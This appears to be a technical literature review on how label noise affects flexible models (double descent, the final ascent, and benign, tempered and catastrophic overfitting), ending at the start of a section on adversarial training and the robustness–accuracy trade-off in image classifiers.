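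In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled examples to correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, their networks stayed above 90% test accuracy with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About ten of those 100 random labels are right by chance, so the correct class receives about 11% of all labels and each wrong class about 10%. As in a nearest-neighbour vote, a lead that small is enough if there are enough votes. The test is mild in one respect, because it keeps every correct label, while mistakes by human labellers usually replace correct labels.

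Networks can therefore memorise pure noise and also learn from data that are mostly noise. Neither ability determines whether wrong labels raise test error more in a larger network than in a smaller one.

### Double descent and the noise rate

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-off*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. Each digit has ten target outputs, one per class, so the network has 40,000 numbers to fit. A network with 50 hidden units has about 40,000 parameters. Test error peaked near that size and then fell again as the networks grew. This pattern is called double descent, and the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly is called the interpolation threshold.

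Linear regression shows why wrong targets do most damage at the threshold. As the number of parameters p approaches the number of examples n, the variance of least-squares predictions at new inputs grows without limit. At p = n, only one set of weights fits the data, and those weights usually have to be very large to reproduce the noise. Above n, least squares can use the smallest of the many sets of weights that fit. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, noise of variance σ² then adds σ²n/(p − n − 1) to the expected error. With 1,000 examples, that is about 10σ² at p = 1,100, 1.0σ² at p = 2,000 and 0.1σ² at p = 11,000. The added error is proportional to σ² on both sides of the threshold, so more noise makes the peak higher.

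In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same dependence on noise in modern image networks, where the peak was faint or absent until they added wrong labels. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) repeated Belkin's MNIST experiment and ran a similar one on CIFAR-10, both at several noise rates. They changed the labels once, before training, and kept the test labels correct. The peak rose with the noise rate on both datasets. It almost vanished on MNIST without added noise, and they attribute what remained to existing labelling errors. Below the threshold, wrong labels did little harm on CIFAR-10 and lowered the test error on MNIST.

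These curves agree with the classical claim that noise hurts flexible models more, but only up to the peak in test error. Beyond that, the same wrong labels can raise test error less in a very wide network than in one near the peak.

### Bias falls while variance rises and falls

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured bias and variance separately in a ResNet34, an image network of 34 layers with shortcut connections between them. They varied the network's width, which is the number of filters in its first group of layers, from 2 to 64. At each width, they split CIFAR-10 at random into two halves, trained a copy of the network on each half, and estimated the variance from how much the two copies disagreed on test images. They did this for three random splits per width.

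Squared bias fell steadily as width increased, as the classical account predicts. Contrary to that account, variance rose to a peak and then fell. The pattern recurred with other architectures, datasets, training-set sizes and strengths of weight decay (the ridge penalty applied to a network). It also helps explain the dip in variance that Geman and colleagues saw in their largest networks in 1992 and attributed to incomplete training.

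Test error is the sum of the bias and variance curves, so its shape depends on their relative size. With correct labels, the bias was much larger, and test error fell steadily with width. Yang and colleagues then replaced a share of the labels with random classes. This increased the variance, and its hump became high enough to make test error rise before falling again. On this account, label noise produces double descent by enlarging an existing hump in the variance.

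They also derived the hump mathematically for a linear network whose first layer is random and fixed. With a weak penalty, the network's variance peaks when it has half as many hidden units as inputs. The derivation assumes correct labels and unlimited data, so all of this variance comes from the random first layer. The result does not show how variance from label noise changes with width.

### The final ascent

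In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) added label noise to this model and found that error can rise again at large widths, which they call the final ascent.

In their model, each input x has d components, and its target is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². A first layer of p hidden units, with random weights that training does not change, feeds a second layer fitted by ridge regression with penalty λ. The variance of the prediction splits into two parts. The clean part comes from the random first layer and the choice of training inputs, and would be there with perfect labels. The noise part is what the targets' errors add. Xue and colleagues let n, d and p grow together, with n growing faster than d, and hold three quantities fixed: the relative width γ = p/d, the scaled penalty λ₀ = λd/n, and the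 noise-to-sample-size ratio κ = σ²d/n. The noise part is then

(κ/2)·[γ + 2λ₀ + 1 − (γ² + (3λ₀ − 2)γ + 2λ₀² + 3λ₀ + 1)/√(γ² + (2λ₀ − 2)γ + λ₀² + 2λ₀ + 1)].

As the penalty shrinks to zero, the formula reduces to κγ = σ²p/n for widths up to d, which is the classical variance of least squares with p parameters. For all greater widths, it reduces to σ²d/n, the variance of least squares on the d original inputs, because a linear network with more than d hidden units can still represent only weighted sums of the inputs. With a positive penalty, the noise part keeps rising with width and approaches σ²d/n from below.

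As width increases, bias falls, and the clean variance rises and then falls. The table shows the total error, which is the sum of the three parts, for κ = 0.5, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Hidden units per input (γ) | Almost no penalty | λ₀ = 0.2 | λ₀ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
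| 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With almost no penalty, test error falls until there are as many hidden units as inputs and then stays level. With a penalty, it falls further and then climbs back to the same 0.50. The stronger penalty gives a lower minimum at a greater width, so error climbs more afterwards. This is surprising because practitioners use stronger regularisation to protect a model from noise. The climb is also small when there is little noise. At κ = 0.05 and λ₀ = 0.2, error rises from a minimum of 0.048 to 0.050. As in least squares, more data offset more noise, because κ is the noise variance divided by the number of examples per input.

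The final ascent in test error occurs because λ stays fixed as the network widens. More hidden units produce a stronger combined signal, so the second layer can make the same predictions with smaller weights, and the penalty restrains it less. If λ grows in proportion to the width, a very wide network reaches an error of κ/(1 + κ), or 0.33 in this example, which is the lowest error possible in the model at any width or penalty. In the theory, the final ascent therefore supports strengthening the penalty in wider networks as much as it supports using narrower ones.

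Xue and colleagues tested the theory outside its limit in simulations with 100 inputs and 20 to 400 examples. With λ = 0.2, the final ascent in test error appeared in every case except the one with 20 examples. Up to about one example per input, adding examples could cause the ascent, and beyond that it made the ascent smaller.

They also studied density, the fraction of weights that training is allowed to change. The remaining weights are chosen at random and held at zero. In a three-layer version of the model, lowering the density to α has exactly the same effect as raising the penalty from λ₀ to λ₀/α. Halving the density at λ₀ = 0.4 is therefore equivalent to raising the penalty to 0.8, the last column of the table, where a wide network does better. They conclude that wide, sparse networks are better suited to noisy labels.

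### From MNIST to Stanford Cars

Real networks are nonlinear and train their first layers, so Xue and colleagues looked for the final ascent in two-layer networks on MNIST and in ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On MNIST, the final ascent appeared at high noise rates even without weight decay. Weight decay of 0.001 lowered the noise rate at which it appeared, as the theory predicts. In other comparisons, a single change to the experimental setup was enough to produce it.

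| Setting | No final ascent | Final ascent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images, 20% random noise | Weight decay 0.0005 | Weight decay 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, all 50,000 images, 40% noise | Random wrong classes | Similar classes, such as cat for dog |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random noise | 10,000 images | 2,500 images |
| MNIST, 60% random noise | 30,000 images | 3,000 images |

Estimates of bias and variance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported the explanation. Variance rose and then fell as networks widened, and at higher noise rates it then rose again. The rise in error can be small, though. With the full CIFAR-10 training set and 30% of its labels wrong, test loss varied by only about 1% across all widths tested.

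Methods designed for wrong labels did not remove the final ascent. One, ELR, penalises a network for moving away from its own earlier predictions, because networks are thought to learn correct labels before wrong ones. Another, DivideMix, discards labels that look wrong and treats those images as unlabelled. With ELR, the final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 at 40% random noise, where ordinary training had not produced it. Xue and colleagues regard these methods as strong regularisation, which would explain why networks of intermediate width benefit most from them.

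The experiment on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs labelled by car model, used real labelling errors from web image searches. Xue and colleagues varied density instead of width because their network, InceptionResNet-v2, is hard to narrow. At noise rates of about 29% and 71%, an intermediate density gave the lowest test loss. This supports the claim that fewer trainable weights can help under realistic noise, but it is not direct evidence about width.

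Xue and colleagues trained one ResNet on CIFAR-10 and either raised its weight decay or lowered its density by removing weights. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting in both cases, but the best density gave a lower error than the best weight decay. Removing weights from a real network therefore does something that a stronger penalty does not, whereas the two are exactly equivalent in the linear model.

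### When widening a network helps

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, recommend using a larger model when labels are wrong. They gave each CIFAR-10 training label a 20% chance of being flipped and trained 16-layer ResNets at seven widths. The widest network was four times as wide as the narrowest, and the parameter counts ranged from about 0.2 to 2.7 million. Accuracy after 200 passes through the data rose with width, fastest among the narrow networks.

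Networks of every width learned the correct pattern about equally well, and their best accuracy during training was nearly the same. The narrow networks then lost more accuracy as they went on to fit the wrong labels. Widening therefore reduced the harm from training too long, but it would have improved accuracy very little if training had stopped at each network's best point.

Wen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier trained on noisy labels. The bound shrinks as the number of parameters per example grows, but the error need not fall with it, so the experiment is better evidence that widening reduces error.

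Several differences in setup could explain why they did not see the final ascent. Their widest network has 64 filters in its first group of layers, whereas Xue and colleagues tested some CIFAR-10 networks with 256, so error may still be falling across all seven widths. They also used all 50,000 images and randomly flipped a modest share of the labels, which keeps the ratio of noise to sample size low. Xue and colleagues also found no final ascent on the full dataset with twice as much random noise and ordinary training.

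Doubling the weight decay was also enough to produce the final ascent at a 20% noise rate with 10,000 images. The use of different measures may add to the disagreement. Wen and colleagues report accuracy, while most of the curves in the other study show test loss, which also rises when a network becomes more confident in the same mistakes. Extending the widening experiment to even wider networks, at several strengths of weight decay, would show whether these differences are enough to explain the disagreement.

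### What wide networks predict near a wrong label

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether wide networks confine each wrong label to a narrow spike, with the right answer everywhere else, and found that they do not. Forests do confine wrong labels this way, and a high-degree polynomial can in one dimension.

Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks with base widths from 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Training ran for 4,000 passes through the data, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The networks needed a width of at least 15 to fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and test error peaked near that width. For each training image, the researchers then made a series of slightly altered copies, each with more fine detail removed. They checked whether the network still gave each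 copy the training label, and how steeply its loss changed across the series.

The smallest networks fitted mostly the correct labels and ignored the wrong ones. Networks near the threshold fitted both, but a small alteration to an image could change their prediction, especially if the image was mislabelled. The widest networks' predictions changed little around images with either kind of label. These networks confidently gave altered copies of a mislabelled image the same wrong label, so the error spread to the surrounding region.

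Test error can still fall, because the correct labels, which are four times as numerous, also get larger and smoother regions. To check this explanation, Gamba and colleagues concentrated the errors in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, changing 80% of the labels in those classes. As the networks widened, test error showed the usual second descent on the 80 untouched classes but not on the 20 corrupted ones. An average over all classes can therefore hide that extra width does not help on the classes with bad labels.

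The altered copies closely resemble the training images, so the experiment does not measure how many new photographs fall inside a wrongly labelled region. That number may be small, because different photographs are rarely near-copies.

Umar and colleagues compared the hidden layers of separately trained networks by finding each test image's nearest neighbour in one network's representation and measuring how near it was in another's. In very wide networks, moderate label noise made almost no difference to these neighbourhoods, but it did change the outputs just before the network converts them into class probabilities. This suggests that wide networks learn much the same features from noisy labels as from clean ones, and that the noise mainly harms the last step, from features to class.

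### Learning a rule behind 80% noise

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used modular arithmetic, which, unlike photographs, has an exact rule against which to check a network. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training data consists of half of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each pair appears only once, so a wrong answer can't be offset by correct answers for the same pair. Liu and Lu gave some of the training pairs wrong answers and trained two-layer networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden units.

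Double descent appeared with several optimisers, noise rates and arithmetic operations. Once a network was large enough to interpolate, making it larger never lowered test accuracy, although accuracy levelled off for two of the activation functions tested. Stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to larger sizes, so a network of a given size could be past the peak in test error under weak decay but still short of it under strong decay.

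Liu and Lu report an exception for a network that uses the same first-layer weights for both numbers. It gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so it cannot memorise different wrong answers for the two. It never fits such noisy labels exactly, however wide it is, and its test accuracy does not rise steadily with size. For networks like this, Liu and Lu suggest that choosing the right penalty may help more than adding units.

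Liu and Lu showed that the ordinary network had learned the rule even at a noise rate of 80%, although its answers suggested otherwise. In a related network with a known exact solution, the weights of each hidden unit follow a cosine wave of one frequency across the numbers 0 to 112. Liu and Lu therefore kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit of the trained network. The filtered network was almost perfect on test pairs, while the deleted part retained most of the memorised wrong answers.

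A large network can memorise noise without losing the rule, but its predictions can still be unreliable. The filter works because the experimenters already know what form the solution takes. A more general method, which classified each whole unit as either generalising or memorising, improved accuracy less because the rule was spread across many units.

Liu and Lu also found that networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than right ones early in training, whereas methods such as ELR assume the reverse. These networks used all the training data in every update, and an MNIST network that Liu and Lu trained the same way also fitted wrong answers faster. Early stopping may therefore be less reliable with such training than it was for the ResNets that Wen and colleagues trained.

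### ImageNet with half the labels wrong

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) reports the most striking tolerance of wrong labels. Peng and Jin trained ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Test accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels and 74.8% when 50% of the labels were wrong.

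Peng and Jin trained the first network for 300 passes through the data and the second for 600, so that both would see the same number of correct labels. They attribute the slight improvement to the extra computation. When they held training at 300 passes, accuracy with 50% wrong labels was 71.1%, so at equal compute the noise lowered accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points. A network trained on clean labels for 600 passes is also needed, to measure the effect of noise under longer training.

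The paper's method of adding label errors matters more. Its written procedure replaces a correct label with a random wrong one at the chosen probability. The paper describes the errors as introduced dynamically, which suggests a fresh draw each time the network sees an image. If so, at a 50% error rate, an image receives its correct label about 300 times over 600 passes and any particular wrong label less than once on average. The network then has no fixed wrong label to memorise, and the correct label is by far the most frequent. A real dataset with 50% wrong labels is a much harder test because it repeats the same mistakes on every pass.

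In the 300-pass comparison, training accuracy was 66.9% at a 50% noise rate, which fits poorly with redrawn labels. No network can predict fresh random errors, so its accuracy on redrawn labels could not stay above 50%. Either the researchers measured training accuracy against the correct labels, or the errors were at least partly fixed. Redrawing is the more likely reading of the procedure, but the training accuracy leaves real doubt.

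The same kind of noise did more harm on smaller datasets. Making 50% of the labels wrong reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 45.9% on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and from 62.3% to 50.8% on a subset with ten. Peng and Jin conclude that a large enough quantity of correct labels overwhelms the noise, which agrees with the role of sample size in the final ascent. But the full dataset also has more classes, so the wrong labels are spread more thinly. At a 50% noise rate, each wrong class receives on average 5.6% of an image's labels when there are ten classes, and 0.05% when there are 1,000. The comparison cannot separate the effect of more correct labels from the effect of more classes. It also uses only one size of network, so it cannot show whether a smaller one would have lost more or less accuracy.

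Peng and Jin tested consistent labeling errors on CIFAR-10 by replacing each affected label with the next class in the list. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was 88.0%, close to the 89.2% with random errors. With half wrong, it was 40.7%, against 85.4% with random errors. At that rate, half the images in each class have the correct label and half have the same wrong one, so no learner, flexible or rigid, can tell from the labels alone which is correct.

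## When fitting every noisy label is harmless and when it is not, 2018 to 2026

How much a wrong label harms an interpolating model depends on how far the label's influence spreads, as the examples of random forests and one nearest neighbour showed. For several kinds of model, theorists have worked out whether this harm disappears as the training set grows.

### Hiding noise in directions that rarely matter

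Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied linear regression with more weights than examples. They showed that the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly, can predict well if the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very slightly in a great many others.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples whose inputs have variance 1 in each of ten strong directions and variance 0.0001 in each of 100,000 weak directions. Only the strong directions affect the true target. The weak parts of any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the model can correct its prediction at one example by putting weight on that example's weak part. This barely changes its predictions at the other examples. Correcting an error of size e this way moves the prediction at a new input by about 0.003e. All 1,000 corrections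 add about 0.01σ² to the expected squared error, where σ² is again the noise variance. Estimating the ten strong weights adds another 0.01σ², as in ordinary least squares with ten parameters. The model therefore fits all of the noise, and its excess risk from that noise is about 2% of σ².

The general result uses the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and two versions of effective rank:

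r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both count the directions left after removing the k strongest, and give less weight to directions much weaker than the rest. If m directions of equal variance remain, both equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the noise contributes

σ²·(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

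to the excess risk, up to constant factors. In the example, k* is 10 and R_{k*} is 100,000, which gives 0.02σ² again.

They call overfitting benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all shrink to zero as n grows, with the largest variance held at 1. The condition on r₀ ensures the model still learns the signal. If all p directions had equal variance, a very large p would make the noise harmless, but the minimum-norm solution would recover only a fraction n/p of the true weights on average.

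These conditions are hard to meet when the list of variances is infinite and stays fixed as data accumulate. If λ_k is proportional to 1/(k^α·ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. Adding the same small variance to every direction is then enough, and a wide range of values for that variance will work. The proof assumes that the inputs are built from independent components, which Bartlett and colleagues note is not true of very wide neural networks. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers the same conditions for the ordinary length of the weight vector, but finds that when length means the sum of the absolute weights, normally distributed inputs and other inputs can give very different results.

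### Three outcomes as data accumulate

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that many interpolating methods, including practical neural networks, are neither benign nor useless. They classify a method by the limit of its expected test error as the number of examples grows on a fixed task.

| Class | Regression | Classification with K equally common classes |
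|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reaches the Bayes-optimal error | Reaches the Bayes-optimal error |
| Tempered | Settles above it | Settles between it and guessing |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit | Equals guessing, 1 − 1/K |

Their main tool is the noise profile, a plot of the limiting test error against the amount of noise added to the training labels. When error is measured on clean test labels, a benign method's profile stays at zero if the task has no other noise, while a tempered method's profile rises with the added noise. One-nearest-neighbour classification is tempered, and its error on clean labels equals the noise rate.

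Joining neighbouring points with straight lines is also tempered. The prediction a fraction t of the way from one example to the next contains (1 − t) times the first example's noise and t times the second's, so its variance is σ²·((1 − t)² + t²), which averages ⅔σ² over t. Adding examples shortens the lines but does not reduce this average. A polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every point is catastrophic, because it can swing far above and below the data between points.

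Singular-kernel smoothing can be benign. It predicts a weighted average of all the training labels. An example's weight grows to infinity as the distance to it shrinks to zero, so the method fits every label exactly. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) analysed a classification version in which an example at distance r has weight 1/r^β. In d dimensions, the distance to the ith nearest example is roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so that example's weight is roughly proportional to i^(−β/d). The table applies this approximation to a million training examples.

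| Exponent β | Weight on the nearest example | Weight on the nearest 1,000 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 0.05% | 3% | Catastrophic |
| d | 7% | 52% | Benign |
| 2d | 61% | 99.9% | Tempered |

With β = 2d, the nearest example outweighs all the others combined, so the smoother copies its label even when that label is wrong. With β = d, the vote includes so many examples that the noise averages out, and nearby examples come to dominate only slowly as the data grows. The nearest thousandth of the examples has about half the weight when there are a million examples, and only three quarters when there are a trillion.

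With β = d/2, distant examples dominate however many there are. Barzilai and colleagues call a method catastrophic if, for some true function, its error stays above a fixed level no matter how low the noise rate is. Mallinar and colleagues use the term only if the method is as bad as guessing. An error that remains as the noise rate approaches zero comes from bias, so "catastrophic" in Barzilai and colleagues' sense does not imply that the method is especially sensitive to noise.

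### A kernel's spectrum and the constant α

Kernel regression can produce all three outcomes and is simple enough to analyse. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Without a ridge penalty, kernel regression returns the function that fits every training label exactly with the smallest norm, where the kernel defines the norm. This is the same as minimum-norm linear regression on an infinite list of features whose variances λᵢ are the kernel's eigenvalues. Kernel regression also approximates very wide neural networks trained by gradient descent when the kernel is the network's neural tangent kernel.

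Mallinar and colleagues find that if λᵢ = i^(−α) with α above 1, the test error tends to ασ². This includes σ² from the noise in the test targets, so the excess risk is (α − 1)σ². They start with an approximation from statistical physics that gives each feature a score Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), the share of that feature's true weight that the fit recovers, with κ set so that the scores add up to n. The limiting error is then σ²·n/(n − ΣLᵢ²). For a power law, replacing the sums with integrals gives ΣLᵢ² = (1 − 1/α)n, so the denominator is n/α and the error is ασ².

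The effective rank, r_k, leads to the same constant. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that overfitting is catastrophic exactly when k/r_k grows without limit. For a power law, r_k is about k/(α − 1), so k/r_k approaches α − 1.

The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power law, and the kernel is catastrophic without a ridge penalty but benign with a fixed positive one. The Laplace kernel, which produces less smooth functions, has α = (d + 1)/d. So does the neural tangent kernel of a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The predicted excess risk for both kernels is σ²/d, which is a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions.

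Simulations with independent random features matched ασ² closely. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same constant when noise dominates the error, but reports that interpolation can be the best choice otherwise. The constant is less reliable for real kernels, whose features are not independent. In one dimension, the Laplace kernel approaches straight-line interpolation as data accumulate, so its excess risk should be ⅔σ². The formula correctly predicts tempered overfitting but gives σ², which is 50% too high. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024), Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues proved that tempered and catastrophic overfitting occur for broader kinds of random features. They too warn that independence between features is important for keeping overfitting tempered.

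### Neural networks stopped early and trained to the end

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with many filters per layer, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped different shares of the training labels, trained the network until it fit every label, and repeated this with increasingly large training sets. More noise led to higher test error at every size, and the error levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Networks trained on all ten classes behaved the same way. The noise profiles, which plot test error against label noise, approached straight lines with a slope of about one, like the profile of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier.

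On photographs of the house numbers 0 and 1, ResNets whose training was stopped at the best point approached zero test error as the training set grew, even when many training labels were wrong. ResNets trained until they fit every label overfitted in a tempered way, meaning that their test error levelled off above zero but below chance. A simpler network on a two-class version of MNIST showed the same difference between one pass through the data and training until it fit every label.

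A regression experiment suggests when further training starts to increase test error. The true target was 1 everywhere, with added noise of variance 1. Test error fell almost to the best possible level early in training, then rose once training error dropped below the noise variance. From that point, the network could reduce its training error further only by fitting noise.

These comparisons test the classical claim well because training time is the only measure of flexibility that changes. Under label noise, longer training moves the network from benign to tempered overfitting. However, no experiment can observe the limit of infinite data, and these datasets were of moderate size. A network stopped early does not interpolate, so its success is not benign overfitting in Bartlett and colleagues' sense.

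### From one input dimension to many

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the number of input dimensions can change whether a network's overfitting is tempered or benign. They study networks with one hidden layer that fit all m training labels. Every true label is positive, and noise makes each training label negative with probability p.

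"From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks" proves that, in one dimension, the error on clean labels is proportional to p, the share of training labels that are wrong. This result assumes that training reaches a local minimum of the weights' total size among networks that fit every example with a fixed margin. When a wrong label lies between two correct ones, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at the wrong label to +1 at the next example, so half of that gap gets the wrong prediction. With m training examples, an average gap covers 1/m of the line and there are about pm wrong labels, so the affected share is proportional to p for any m. Under a weaker assumption about where training ends, the paper proves only that the error lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p.

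In high dimensions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. If the network fits every positive example separately, the total squared size of its weights grows with the number of positive examples. If it instead uses the constants added inside the hidden units to give all inputs a positive output, and then makes an exception for each negative example, the total grows only with the number of negatives. If p is small enough, networks with nearly the smallest possible weights therefore predict positive almost everywhere. The proof needs the dimension to exceed a multiple of m², along with some logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, while m² for the full training set is 2.5 billion.

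In experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to nearly benign as the dimension rose, well outside the range that the theorems cover. When p was close to one half, substantial error remained even in the highest dimension tested. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made almost no difference. The constant target makes this an easy test, as it did in Wyner and colleagues' simulations. It is also why the added constants are decisive. Kornowski and colleagues prove that without them, a network of two hidden units does no better than guessing after fitting a single negative label.

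### Smooth functions in a fixed number of dimensions

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved a more general result for smooth interpolating functions. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function together with its derivatives up to some order k, averaged using a power q. They consider every interpolating function whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, whatever method produced it. If the number of dimensions d is fixed and k lies between d/q and 1.5d/q, the excess risk stays above

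C·γ^(−qd/(kq − d))

with high probability for all large enough n, where C is a positive constant that does not depend on n.

The proof adds up the volume of the regions around noisy labels where the fitted function is wrong. A constant share of the n examples have noisy labels and no other example within a distance of about n^(−1/d). A function with a limited norm that fits such a label cannot change fast enough to avoid being wrong in a ball around the example. The ball's radius is proportional to n^(−1/d), so its volume is proportional to 1/n. The number of balls grows in proportion to n, so their total volume does not shrink as data are added.

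This rules out benign overfitting for these functions, but the harm may be small because the constant C may be small. The bound also weakens quickly for less smooth functions. In three dimensions with q = 2 and k = 2, the bound is proportional to γ^(−6), so doubling the allowed norm makes it 64 times smaller.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, had already shown how to avoid this kind of result. They proved that in fixed dimension, kernel methods with moderate derivatives overfit harmfully if their training error stays below the noise variance by a constant fraction, even if they don't fit every label exactly. They then added a very narrow spike to an ordinary kernel. The broad part of the kernel learns the signal much as ridge regression would, and the spikes fit the remaining noise at each example. If the spikes narrow at the right rate as the amount of data grows,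 overfitting becomes benign even in one or two dimensions, and the error can fall almost as fast as that of the best regularised methods.

In one neural network experiment, researchers added a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU function. With 15 noisy training points on a circle and 20,000 hidden units, an ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified network fitted every training point and still came close to the best possible error. An experiment this small shows that such networks can be built and trained, but gives little evidence about larger datasets.

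### Why the theorems agree

The benign results of Bartlett and colleagues and of Kornowski and colleagues mostly assume that the dimension grows with the sample, whereas the harmful results hold it fixed. If the dimension grows fast enough, each new example brings nearly unused directions in which the model can store its noise. In a fixed number of dimensions, the gaps between examples shrink until a smooth function cannot return to the right answer between them. The spiky kernel avoids this problem by allowing steeper changes as the gaps shrink. Bartlett and colleagues also found a narrow benign case for a fixed infinite list of variances, which reappears in Mallinar and colleagues' kernel theorem. In that theorem, variances that fall faster, as a power law, give tempered overfitting.

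The limit that better describes a real dataset depends on how the dataset grows. Collecting more photographs at the same resolution leaves the number of pixels unchanged, which favours the fixed-dimension results, and the Wide ResNet experiment is consistent with them. But any single dataset has a fixed size, and at that size a tempered method may do little harm if the noise is low or the dimension is high.

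### What interpolation leaves open

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five interpolating learners on the same kind of task. One feature with eight values determines the true label, 16 binary features are irrelevant, and noise flips 15% of labels on average. The memorise-and-smooth learner returns the recorded label for an input it has seen before, and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the useful feature. The 4,096 training examples cover fewer than 1% of the possible inputs. The last column shows, in bits, how unpredictable a learner's answer to a new input is across freshly drawn training sets.

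| Learner | Excess risk | Variation in predictions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.064 | 0.406 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.125 | 0.642 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.131 | 0.660 |

All five learners fitted the noisy labels almost perfectly, yet their excess risks differ by a factor of more than 100. Nikolaou proves that every learner that interpolates exactly stores the same amount of label noise, so the amount stored cannot explain the difference. The variation in predictions ranks the learners correctly because it measures how much of that noise affects predictions on new inputs. It corresponds to the variance term in the classical bias-variance decomposition, so it does not measure bias.

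The classical account is therefore right that noise harms a model by adding variance, but interpolation does not determine how large that variance is. A flexible model's tolerance of label noise depends more on what it predicts between training examples. Fitting noisy labels with narrow spikes preserves accuracy only because ordinary test inputs rarely fall inside the spikes, and an adversary may be able to move an input into one.

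## Whether adversarial robustness costs accuracy, 2018 to 2026

A classifier can be right on nearly every ordinary test input and still be wrong on inputs very close to them. Adversarial training, which trains the model on such nearby inputs, makes a network much harder to attack but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers have attributed this drop to the tasks themselves, to classifiers that are too simple, and to having too little data for such flexible networks.

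### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over examples (x, y). Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that a perturbation δ within the size limit ε can cause:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel separately. With ε = 8/255, every pixel may change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They start from a random point within the limit and take several small steps in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, they return any pixel that has exceeded the limit to within it. Then they update θ on the perturbed image. With ten steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as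 in ordinary training.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training affects standard accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several limits on perturbation size and attacked each trained network at the limit used in its training. The same ResNet had a standard accuracy of 92.2% with ordinary training.

| Limit ε | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
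|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

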